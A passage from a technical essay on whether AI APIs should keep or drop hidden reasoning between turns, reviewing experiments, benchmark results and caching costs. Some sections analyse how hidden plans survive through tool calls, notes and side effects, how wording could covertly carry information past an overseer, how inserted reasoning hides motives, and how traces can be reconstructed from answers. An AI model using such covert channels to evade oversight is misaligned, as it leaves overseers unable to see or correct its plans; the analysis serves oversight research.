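- **The model processes the record afresh.** As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which depend on everything that came before. The stored numbers for an answer therefore depend on the reasoning in front of it. *PeekKV* (2026), a paper about shrinking this store, includes a derivation in which removing one token's entry leaves the other tokens' keys untouched. A provider that deleted only the entries for the reasoning and reused the rest would still be passing some of it on. Ordinary prompt caching avoids the problem, because removing the reasoning changes the prefix of everything after it.
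- **No reasoning summary comes back.** The summary is made from R. If the application adds it to the history, or the user copies a sentence of it into the next message, R has another route to Y.
- **The model itself stays the same.** The provider must not train it on the reasoning between the two turns.
- **The random choices are new.** Models usually pick each token partly at random. If both turns used the same random numbers, R and Y could agree without either affecting the other.
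- **V includes everything that the application acts on.** OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing, for instance. If a program switches to another model after a long bout of reasoning, that number belongs in V too.

### A choice that leaves no trace

Suppose a user asks a model to pick a number from 1 to 8 and keep it secret. The model picks 5 in its hidden reasoning and answers only "I have chosen". If each number was equally likely, the choice holds 3 bits of information, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The model would give the same answer for any of the eight numbers, so I(R;V) is zero and dropping the reasoning removes all 3 bits.

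If the user then asks for the number, a model without its earlier reasoning has to pick again. It will return 5 one time in eight, and ten repeats of the second turn may produce six different numbers. If the API keeps the reasoning, all ten repeats should produce 5.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that anything survived, however, because models favour some numbers over others. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a number from 1 to 10 and added a fixed acknowledgement that the model had done so. They then asked, in a separate conversation for each number, whether it was the one the model had thought of. When the models did say yes, it was most often to 7. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and never to 1 or 2.

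Such a bias can look a lot like memory. Suppose a model picks 7 with probability 0.65 and each of the other seven numbers with probability 0.05. Two independent picks would agree 44% of the time. The choice also carries only about 1.9 bits of information, because 7 is so likely.

Huang and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on which number a model tends to choose. If a model holds one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of answering yes to each of the ten numbers must add up to 1. For nine of the 17 models the sum was 0.01 or less, meaning they almost always answered no. GPT-4o's sum was 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so its closeness to 1 depended on the range. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a sum of 0.64.

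Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a similar game on two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked for their choice, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

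Shkolnikov's program wrote the "DONE" itself, so the models had produced no reasoning to lose. But a model that had reasoned, chosen and then lost its reasoning would read exactly the same text, so it would answer the same way.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment, which compared dropping the reasoning with keeping it. The model hosted a game of Hangman, choosing a secret word and showing where each guessed letter occurred. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In the first copy, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a specific candidate. There were five candidates, all of which fitted the letters so far, and one was the word the model had given in the first copy. A model passed only if it answered yes to that word and no to the other four. In a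 second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness who was questioned by a medical student.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning dropped | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, reasoning dropped | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

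Each figure comes from 50 games. The Hangman results are very clear, but the diagnosis game shows that a model can fail even when it has its reasoning. Qwen3-32B often gave the illness away, which counted as a failure. The low scores don't measure how often a model changes its word. gpt-oss-20b usually failed by denying all five candidates, which is arguably the honest reply from a model that can't see any word.

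Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model limited to the public conversation can't be relied on to play such games correctly. Suppose two words still fit the letters. Eventually the player will guess a letter that is in only one of them, and the correct reply will depend on which word the model chose. But the model reads the same text whichever word it chose, so its chances of giving each reply are the same, and it will sometimes reply wrongly for at least one of the words. The proof requires that the model could have chosen either word, because a model that chose "jazz" in every game would play perfectly without memory.

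### A plan that shows in a tool call

Most hidden reasoning leaves more evidence in the visible conversation than a secret number does. Suppose a user asks a model to speed up a slow program, and the model is equally likely to choose plan A, rewriting the database queries, or plan B, storing finished results for reuse. The probability that it calls a tool to list the slowest queries is 0.9 under plan A and 0.2 under plan B. After the call, the model gives a progress report that reveals nothing more about its plan, and the API drops the reasoning.

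The call occurs in 55% of conversations, 45% under plan A and 10% under plan B. Anyone who sees it can therefore put the probability of plan A at

0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The absence of the call is informative too, since it lowers the probability of plan A to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

At the start, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice of plan. Seeing the call reduces it to 0.68 bits, and seeing no call reduces it to 0.50. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is about 0.60 bits, so whether the call appears provides about 0.40 bits of information about the plan.

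How much of that information reaches the next turn depends on how the model uses it. If the model always chooses the plan that the record makes more likely, it continues the original plan in 85% of conversations, and all 0.40 bits are preserved. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, choosing plan A 82% of the time after a call, it continues the original plan about 75% of the time, and only 0.18 bits are preserved. A model with no information would continue the original plan 50% of the time.

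This evidence accumulates across tool calls. If the model made a second call with the same probabilities, and the two calls were related only through the plan, seeing both would raise the probability of plan A to 0.95. Together, the two calls would provide about 0.61 bits of information about the plan on average. Forty tool calls could reveal the plan almost completely, though later calls usually repeat some of what earlier ones revealed.

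Only a reader who knows how often each plan leads to the call can calculate the 0.82. The model that made the call has the same tendencies when it rereads the record, so it may be well placed to infer the plan. A human overseer who knows less about those tendencies may learn less from the same record.

### What in the record can carry influence

Dropped reasoning can still influence later turns, most obviously through the answer, where a model normally states its conclusions. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) measures how useful a conclusion is on its own. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on two sets of questions, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave accuracy within 2 percentage points of keeping all of it. Removing that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. If the answer also states the conclusion, dropping the reasoning may lose little that matters for the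 same question. It could lose more if the user next asks about something else that came up in the reasoning.

What an answer leaves out can also reflect the reasoning behind it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Nearly every list included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to avoid him, and let the model continue. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists with the expected name fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the inserted sentence.

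If the reasoning were dropped, a list without Einstein would still be in the record, but the motive for leaving him out would be much harder to find. Hao and colleagues used sentences that either gave a mild reason, such as the misuse of Einstein's name in propaganda, or declared a hatred of humans. For Qwen3-235B, the expected name still appeared in 7.1% of lists after the mild reason and 8.1% after the hateful one, so a reader can infer almost nothing from a missing name about which reason the model followed. Without the reasoning, the model has to base any later explanation on the list and the rest of the record.

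Wording is a less obvious channel. In the number game, a model that wrote "I have chosen" for odd numbers and "I've picked one" for even numbers would pass on one of the 3 bits, and no ordinary reader would notice. This could also happen without a deliberate code, since the model's tone might be more or less confident depending on how many alternatives it considered. The difference only affects the next turn if the model responds to it.

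A model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), altering a model's past replies changed later turns, even when the text stayed about the same length. The effect depended strongly on which reply was altered. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases where a detail the model invented in one turn led to a wrong answer several turns later. Leaving out the past replies recovered some of the lost accuracy. A mistake in hidden reasoning can therefore affect later turns even after the reasoning is dropped, if the mistake made it into a reply.

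Tool calls often reveal more of the model's reasoning than its answers do, because they have to be specific to work. A search for "timeout setting changed March" contains a guess about the cause of a fault and its date, and the model may have mentioned neither to the user. The order of the calls also reveals some of the reasoning. With gpt-oss, less of the reasoning would survive if the operator followed OpenAI's rule literally and also removed the built-in tool calls.

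The effects of tool calls can outlast the conversation. If a model renames a function because of a plan it formed in hidden reasoning, the new name will still be there in a later session that has none of the old messages. An email it sent will also remain, as will any reply. Deleting the whole record of the conversation wouldn't remove these effects, and the model will see them again whenever it opens the file or the inbox.

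Notes can carry almost all of a model's reasoning forward. Baldelli and colleagues also tested giving each model a short private note, which it rewrote in full at every turn. With the note kept and the reasoning dropped, Hangman scores rose to between 76% and 100%. The notes typically took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the kept reasoning. Developers can therefore use notes to save space, but dropping the reasoning does very little to stop a plan if the model can write the plan down somewhere it will read later.

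A compaction summary can carry information from the hidden reasoning that appears nowhere else in the record, but only if the program or model that writes the summary can read that reasoning. A summary written only from the visible record can't add anything about the reasoning, but it can make a conclusion more prominent, and that alone may matter a good deal. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models worked through 100-turn dialogues with either the full history or a verified summary of the current state. Between turns 21 and 100, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was higher with the summary than with the full history, by 0.575 for Llama-3 70B and 0.630 for Gemma 3 12B.

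### Reaching the same plan again

A plan can also return when no information about it has survived, because the model may work out the same plan again when it rereads the user's original request. This is re-derivation, as opposed to transmission, in which the old reasoning left something in V that affects the next output.

The difference depends on what the model would have done in the second turn if its first reasoning had gone another way. Suppose it had chosen plan B instead of plan A in the first turn. If it would still follow A in the second, the plan comes from the request and the model's tendencies, but if it would follow B, the record transmitted the choice. The tool call in the earlier example counts as transmission because a different plan would usually have left a different record, even though the model has to infer the plan from the call.

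Mutual information with the shared context held fixed measures only the information transmitted between turns. If a model forms plan A every time, its plan has no uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero even though the plan appears in every turn.

Dropping the reasoning therefore works best against harmful plans that a model forms only rarely. If a model forms a harmful plan in one run out of a thousand, and nothing in V reveals it, dropping the reasoning brings the risk in the next turn back to about one in a thousand. If the model forms the plan in 95% of runs because of how its developer trained it, dropping the reasoning leaves that tendency in place, and the model will form the plan again in about 95% of second turns.

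Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested how well eight open-weight models work without their earlier reasoning. The tasks came from a standard benchmark in which a model uses software tools over two to eight user turns. They deleted all reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and results, as well as the current turn's reasoning.

Qwen3-8B completed 34.9% of its tasks with its earlier reasoning dropped, against 34.4% with it kept. On one task, it needed six calls with the reasoning. Without it, the model worked out the same plan again and succeeded after 410 calls. Another task took only one extra call. Li and colleagues describe this as re-derivation, and the 410 calls are hard to explain if the model still knew its plan. But the old calls and their results remained in the context, so they may also have transmitted some of the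 plan. The study wasn't designed to distinguish re-derivation from transmission.

An unchanged success rate can also mean that the old reasoning had little effect in the first place. Qwen3-32B scored 56.5% with all its earlier reasoning, 55.0% with none, and between 53.0% and 56.0% when Li and colleagues deleted a quarter, a half or three quarters of it. They accept that they can't tell from these figures whether the model re-derived the deleted reasoning or wasn't using it anyway. By contrast, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3–5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark family.

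Baichuan-M2-32B did far worse without its earlier reasoning, succeeding in 3 of 573 sessions, compared with 309 of 596 when the reasoning was kept. On one task that it had previously solved in four calls, it made a single call and stopped. It evidently couldn't recover what it needed from the remaining record, so whether the record is enough depends on the model. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, if the model was trained on conversations that included reasoning before each earlier answer.

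### How much an answer reveals about its reasoning

If a separate model could rebuild hidden reasoning from the answer alone, that would suggest that much of the reasoning's content remains after it is dropped. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tries to do this with a method called Trace Inversion. The paper aims to show that hiding reasoning traces, the full text of a model's reasoning, doesn't stop a competitor from training on the model's abilities, but its first part bears directly on what an answer reveals about the reasoning behind it.

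They collected questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, and had a reasoning model answer 10,000 of them with its trace visible. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to produce the trace from only the question and the answer. Another version also received a short summary of the reasoning. They applied the trained model to answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, and compared the traces it produced with the real ones.

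In the realistic version of the attack, the training traces came from a much weaker model than R1. The table also includes an untrained model that was only told to write the trace, and a model trained on R1's own traces, which roughly shows the best the method could do.

| How the traces were produced | What the model saw | Average length in tokens | Word overlap (F1) | Overlap in sequence (ROUGE-L) |
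|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Question and answer | 1,040 | 37.6 | 18.0 |
| Trained on a weaker model's traces | Question and answer | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
| Trained on a weaker model's traces | Question, answer and summary | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Trained on R1's traces | Question and answer | 6,021 | 57.1 | 28.0 |

R1's real traces averaged about 6,131 tokens. The F1 score combines the share of the invented trace's tokens that appear in the real trace with the share of the real trace's tokens that appear in the invented one, ignoring order. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both traces, with gaps allowed. The maximum for each score is 100.

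Dropping the reasoning normally leaves a model with the question and answer but no summary, so the second row is the closest match. The untrained model already scored an F1 of 37.6, so the trained model's 49 does not mean that half the reasoning survived. Two texts about the same vectors will share numbers, symbols and phrases such as "let me check" even if neither is a reconstruction of the other. The untrained model also wrote far shorter traces, so part of the improvement probably comes from length. The ROUGE-L score rises by less than four points.

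A trace can also explain an answer well without being the one that produced it. If R1 solves an equation by substitution in one run and by elimination in the next, and gives the same short answer both times, the answer doesn't show which method it used. A model trained to reconstruct traces will still write a fluent one using one method or the other. A fair test would compare the reconstruction with two real traces for the same question and answer, one of them from the run that produced the answer. If the reconstruction resembled both equally, the score would measure what is predictable from the question.

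Zhang and colleagues write that they can't tell whether their reconstructed traces match the true ones for closed models such as GPT-5.4 mini, but that this doesn't matter for their purpose, which was to produce useful training material. Another small model scored 29.7% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, after training on the reconstructions from the second row. It scored 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone and 43.7% after training on the real traces.

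Some reconstructions were better for training than the originals. On a mathematics test, a student model scored 74.1% when trained on reconstructed traces from a model that had learned from R1's own, and 72.2% when trained on R1's real traces. The researchers attribute this to the dead ends and changes of direction in real traces, whereas the reconstructions go straight to the answer. But a model continuing its own work may need those dead ends. The study is therefore decent evidence that a plausible line of reasoning can be rebuilt from an answer, but weak evidence that the answer preserves the original reasoning.

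### An experiment to measure the surviving influence

Measuring the influence directly requires a model whose reasoning the researcher can edit. Sealed reasoning blocks can't be edited, so the researcher would have to use an open-weight model or work at the provider.

1. Give the model a first task and let it reason. Make two versions of the reasoning that differ only in the plan, one with plan A and one with plan B.
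2. From each version, let the model write its answer and tool calls again, and run the tools in separate copies of the same environment.
3. Remove the reasoning from both conversations and have the model process what remains from scratch.
4. Send the same second user message to both, sample the next turn many times, and count how often the model follows plan A.

If the model follows plan A equally often in both kinds of conversation, the original choice of plan has no surviving influence that this count can detect. In the database example, a model that picked in proportion to the probabilities would follow plan A in about 75% of the conversations that began with A and 25% of those that began with B. The surviving influence is the difference, 50 percentage points. With 200 conversations of each kind, chance could move that difference by 8 or 9 points either way.

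A researcher can easily get the second step wrong by editing the reasoning but leaving the old answer in place. The two records will then be identical once the reasoning is dropped, and the test will show no influence, however much would normally survive. That version is still useful for checking that the reasoning was actually dropped. Any difference beyond chance would mean that the reasoning was still reaching the model by another route, such as a cache.

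Two more comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first would repeat the experiment with the reasoning left in to measure the plan's total influence, and then report the influence that remains after dropping the reasoning as a share of that total. The second would give the model the same two user messages without the first-turn reasoning or answer, and count how often it still arrives at plan A. This count is a rough measure of how often the model re-derives the plan.

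No published study appears to have carried out the whole sequence. Hao and colleagues did the first two steps, editing the reasoning and having the models write new answers. But they seem to have left the edited reasoning in view when they asked their follow-up question, since one model's reply describes an instruction in its "private 'think' section". Li and colleagues dropped real reasoning and compared the results, but never changed its content. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* starts from altered replies, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

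Together these studies make it likely that some of the reasoning's influence survives its removal, because reasoning changes answers and earlier answers change later ones. They don't show how much survives, since the part of an answer that the reasoning changed may be irrelevant to the user's next request. Leaving Einstein off a list will matter if the user asks for a biography of everyone on it, but probably not if the user asks for the list in alphabetical order.

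## What each design does to performance and cost

In July 2026, OpenAI almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings, one of which let the model read its earlier reasoning. In experiments on smaller open-weight models, results have ranged from a very large gain to a small loss. The result probably depends on how the developer trained the model and whether the old reasoning is still true when the model reads it again.

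### OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The model makes a move, receives the new frame as text, and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

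A harness is the program that connects a model to a benchmark and decides how much of the history the model reads. With the official harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%. These scores puzzled OpenAI's researchers because GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, so they looked through some of the attempts.

The official harness discarded all hidden reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early moves too.

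OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the earlier reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI published scores with neither reasoning retention nor compaction and with both, but not with either one alone, so the 25-point gain is for the two combined. OpenAI does say that keeping the reasoning led the model to spend less time on each action and follow more coherent strategies, and that compaction then raised the score and reduced output further. Retention probably accounts for a good part of the gain, but the published figures don't show how much.

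OpenAI also doesn't say whether the official harness sends each new frame as a tool result or as a user message, so it is unclear whether the comparison is about tool rounds or user turns. Either way, nobody gives the model a new instruction during a game, so a game is more like a long series of tool calls than a chat. Discarding the reasoning after every action removes more than the old default did in a tool loop, where reasoning was kept until the user wrote again. The result is therefore good evidence for keeping reasoning while a task is in progress, but weaker evidence for keeping it when a user comes back with a different request.

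OpenAI tested its own model in its own harness and ended the post by recommending its own API, so it had no obvious reason to look for games where the old reasoning did harm.

### ARC Prize's reason for a generic harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) repeats the comparison for a newer model. This time ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, ran the tests itself, using its Semi-Private games, which aren't public, unlike the demonstration games.

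ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which visible notes to carry forward. ARC Prize uses this design because it wants a like-for-like comparison between providers and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Its second harness, Provider Adapter, keeps the model's sealed reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

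| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When both harnesses run at the same level, the gap shrinks from about 80 points at low effort to 36 at maximum effort. This suggests that a model can make up for some, but not all, of the missing context by reasoning more at each step. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, and used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

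These figures again reflect both kept reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also lists scores of 35.2% and 96.7% at an effort of "none", but it's hard to know what these scores measure because, according to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra rejects that setting. If "none" did mean no reasoning at all, something other than kept reasoning would have to explain the gap between them.

OpenAI objects that a generic harness doesn't match how people use the models in ChatGPT and Codex. This is a fair point for a developer choosing a model for a product. It is less convincing as a rule for all comparisons, because a score obtained with a provider's own context features reflects those features as well as the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, which seems like the right approach.

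The Standard harness isn't a pure test of dropping reasoning either, because the model can write notes. In the Hangman experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, a short private note recovered most of what the model lost when its reasoning was dropped. GPT-6 Astra's notes were precise and included a shorthand it invented for each game, but they fell well short of the full context.

The games are also unusually well suited to keeping earlier reasoning. ARC Prize describes their mechanics as deterministic, so a rule the model works out on its tenth move will normally still hold on its hundredth, whereas a conclusion it reaches early in a conversation with a person is more likely to stop being true.

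### The smaller gains from 2025

In its 2025 tutorial for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that including the reasoning items improved scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, by about 3%. The prompt and setup were otherwise the same. OpenAI doesn't say whether it means 3 percentage points or 3% of the score without those items.

The 3% gain must come from tool rounds. The API removed the reasoning from earlier user turns for both models, so sending reasoning back could only help within the current turn. The gain is therefore not evidence for carrying reasoning from one user turn to the next.

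OpenAI also reported that cache use rose from 40% to 80% when it switched from its older Completions API to the Responses API. If these are shares of the input tokens, the same input to o4-mini would fall from 70% of the full price to 40%, because cached input cost 75% less than uncached input. This figure too is mostly about tool rounds, since neither API let those models read reasoning from earlier user turns. OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from any other differences between the two APIs.

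### Why training matters

OpenAI trains its newer models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, which is summarized when it grows too long. A model trained this way could learn to leave its plan in the hidden reasoning and look it up later, since nothing in training would reward it for repeating the plan in an answer. If the API then drops the reasoning, the model would lose the plan.

A model trained without its earlier reasoning could also have trouble when that reasoning is kept. In training, it has to put whatever it will need later into its answers and tool calls, and it may not learn to check whether old reasoning still applies.

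GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% is therefore the score of a model trained to keep its earlier reasoning but tested without it. A model trained for dropping might have done better in the official harness. OpenAI's comparison is a good reason for developers to use GPT-5.6 as OpenAI trained it, but a provider can't use it to decide how to train the next model. That decision would require training two copies of a model, one for keeping reasoning and one for dropping it, and testing both under both designs.

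*Clarification Is Not Enough (2026)*, which studies how models answer ambiguous questions, comes a little closer to such a test. Researchers trained a LLaMA model on dialogues with added reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model did worse than one trained on the dialogues alone when its input contained no reasoning, but substantially better when reasoning was supplied. However, this reasoning came from another model and may simply have given useful hints about the answer, so it only loosely resembles old reasoning in a conversation.

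In tool-use tests of eight open-weight models, Li and colleagues found that the effect of deleting the reasoning from earlier user turns ranged from a 3.9-point gain in success rate to a 51.3-point loss. Parameter count doesn't explain this variation, since the effect differed by up to 51.5 points among the three models with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues treat sensitivity to deletion as a property of each model version, and recommend measuring it again after any retraining, with one run that keeps the reasoning and one that deletes it.

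One run of each design may not be enough to detect small effects. With all its reasoning kept, Qwen3-8B completed 231, 286 and 302 of the 794 tasks in three runs that differed only in their random seed, a spread of 9 percentage points.

A spread this wide could also explain the gain of about 3–5% that *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports for the same model, unless that figure averages over several runs. The standard Qwen3 template removes earlier reasoning, so if training matters as much as it seems to, the effect should be small.

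### When kept reasoning helps, and when it misleads

Reasoning can help a model by giving it time to compute before it acts and, if the reasoning is kept, notes to consult later. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these two effects in *Computation, Not Memory*, using a small file-system task with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The model had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. It saw the state of every lock at the start. Every two commands, a background job flipped the lock on one file and reported which file, but not whether it was now locked. The model could always work out which files were locked from the history of commands and results, which stayed in its input.

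When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not it could read its earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by 0.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

When the task grew from eight turns to sixteen, with seven lock changes, keeping the reasoning cut the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also produced new reasoning at every step. This supports the claim that old reasoning matters more in longer tasks, though the evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task.

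Mouseli and Moayedi also found that a model's outdated conclusions can mislead it. They picked points where one of the model's earlier replies had correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced that the file's lock had flipped. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning and could read only its past commands and their results, it wrongly moved the newly locked file in 10 of 75 cases. When it could also read its earlier replies, it did so in 31 of 75.

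New reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had flipped earlier in the conversation, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements cut these errors from 26 to 13, so part of the problem was keeping track of the order of events.

This is decent evidence for the worry about stale reasoning, but it supports dropping reasoning less than it first appears to, because the misleading statements were in the model's visible replies. An API that drops only the hidden reasoning would have kept them.

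In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the model's current reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The model followed the substituted reasoning even though it contradicted the actual history. If a model copies a mistaken conclusion from old reasoning into its new reasoning, it may not correct the mistake even when the visible record contains the right facts.

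*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit (2026)* has the most direct evidence about conversations between a model and another speaker. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-Flash with and without its earlier reasoning on four kinds of dialogue, adding 2,613 conversations for the version that kept it. Keeping the reasoning lowered the average score in social role-play and emotional support, and the average donation when the model tried to persuade someone to give to charity. Only bargaining improved, where the model's average margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

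Keeping the reasoning didn't reliably make the new reasoning shorter either. The average amount per decision fell in emotional support and role-play, making role-play cheaper, though its scores also fell. It rose in charity persuasion and bargaining, so the improvement in bargaining came at a higher cost. One possible explanation for the lower scores is that the other speaker's mood and intentions change during a conversation, making an old plan less useful than in a game with fixed rules, but the study doesn't test this.

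Anthropic says that keeping earlier reasoning doesn't harm its own models' performance. These results don't refute that claim, but they are a good reason to test it on an application's own conversations. OpenAI recommends keeping earlier reasoning, but also says that a fuller context window can slightly reduce performance.

### The price of rereading

Keeping earlier reasoning makes the input longer, but it can shorten the output if the model has less to work out again. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, and many times as much as cached input tokens, so a small reduction in new reasoning can offset the cost of a much longer input.

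Suppose a model writes 4,000 reasoning tokens in each user turn. By turn 20, it has 19 earlier turns behind it and carries 76,000 tokens of old reasoning. OpenAI has listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If all the old reasoning is in the cache, one request reads it for

76,000 × $0.40 / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.03.

The same money buys 1,520 output tokens. Keeping the reasoning therefore pays for itself at turn 20 if it saves more than 1,520 tokens of new reasoning, or 38% of a normal turn. In general, the saving has to exceed

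old reasoning tokens × cached input price / output price.

Promotional pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol ran only until November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, so the $4 price may be out of date. Several newer models have a larger discount for cached input. The table repeats the calculation with late-2026 prices from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Reading 76,000 cached tokens | Same cost in output tokens |
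|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $20 | $0.030 | 1,520 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $50 | $0.076 | 1,520 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $40 | $0.030 | 760 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.015 | 760 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.015 | 380 |

At these prices, retention looks cheap if each user turn has only one request, as the calculation assumes, but every tool round adds another request that reads the old reasoning again. With two tool rounds, turn 20 has three requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have to save 4,560 output tokens across the turn to offset the cost. With forty tool rounds, it would have to save more than 62,000, though a turn that long also gives it many more chances to do so.

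The newest reasoning costs more than the rest because the provider charges extra to cache text for the first time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for this, which is $5 per million tokens here. If the previous turn was a single request, its 4,000 reasoning tokens must now be cached. Caching them costs $0.02 and raises the saving needed at turn 20 from 1,520 to 2,440 tokens.

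The cost of rereading also grows with every turn, while retention can save at most the cost of that turn's new reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two amounts are equal at turn 51, when the model carries 200,000 tokens of old reasoning. Reading those tokens costs as much as writing 4,000 new ones, so keeping them would save no money even if the model did no new reasoning. This favors compaction long before turn 51.

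Finally, the cache expires. Anthropic offers cache storage for five minutes or an hour, and writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price. If a user of GPT-5.6 Sol comes back after the cache has expired, reading 76,000 tokens costs about $0.30 instead of $0.03, before any charge for caching them again. To break even, keeping those tokens would then have to save 15,200 output tokens, almost four turns' worth of reasoning.

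The studies differ widely on whether such savings are realistic. A sixfold cut in output, as in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test, would cover the cost of keeping the reasoning many times over in a conversation like this one. In the charity and bargaining dialogues with Qwen3.8-Flash, keeping the earlier reasoning led the model to produce more new reasoning, so the developer would have paid more for both the old and the new. Dropping reasoning can also create extra work even when the success rate stays stable, as on the task that took Qwen3-8B 410 tool calls instead of six.

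### How dropping breaks the cached prefix

Dropping the reasoning makes the provider reprocess text that it could otherwise have read from the cache. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* explains that a cache hit requires a request to start with the same prefix as an earlier one. Suppose the cached text contains a question, the model's reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result, in that order. When the user writes again and the API removes the reasoning, the call comes straight after the question. The new request then matches the cached text only up to the question, and the provider has to process everything after it again.

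Keeping earlier reasoning preserves the cache, and clearing it invalidates the cache from that point on. Anthropic's *Context editing* states this rule for Claude. OpenAI described the same effect in its 2025 tutorial, where the first request of a new user turn couldn't get a full cache hit because the earlier reasoning had been dropped.

Removing old reasoning adds little cost in a chat without tools, because the only text after it is the previous answer, which would have been new input anyway. But a coding agent may have read 50,000 tokens of files in the previous turn. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, reading these from the cache costs $0.02, while processing and storing them again costs $0.25. The $0.23 difference is more than seven times what it cost to read 76,000 tokens of old reasoning in the example.

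Dropping can therefore cost more on input alone, even if keeping the old reasoning doesn't reduce how much new reasoning the model generates. In the example, this happens when the previous turn has more than about 6,600 tokens of tool calls and results after its first piece of reasoning. Dropping adds this extra cost only once per user message, because the shortened history stays the same for the rest of the turn. If the old reasoning is kept, rereading it costs $0.03 with every request. With 50,000 tokens of files, keeping becomes the more expensive design again at the eighth request.

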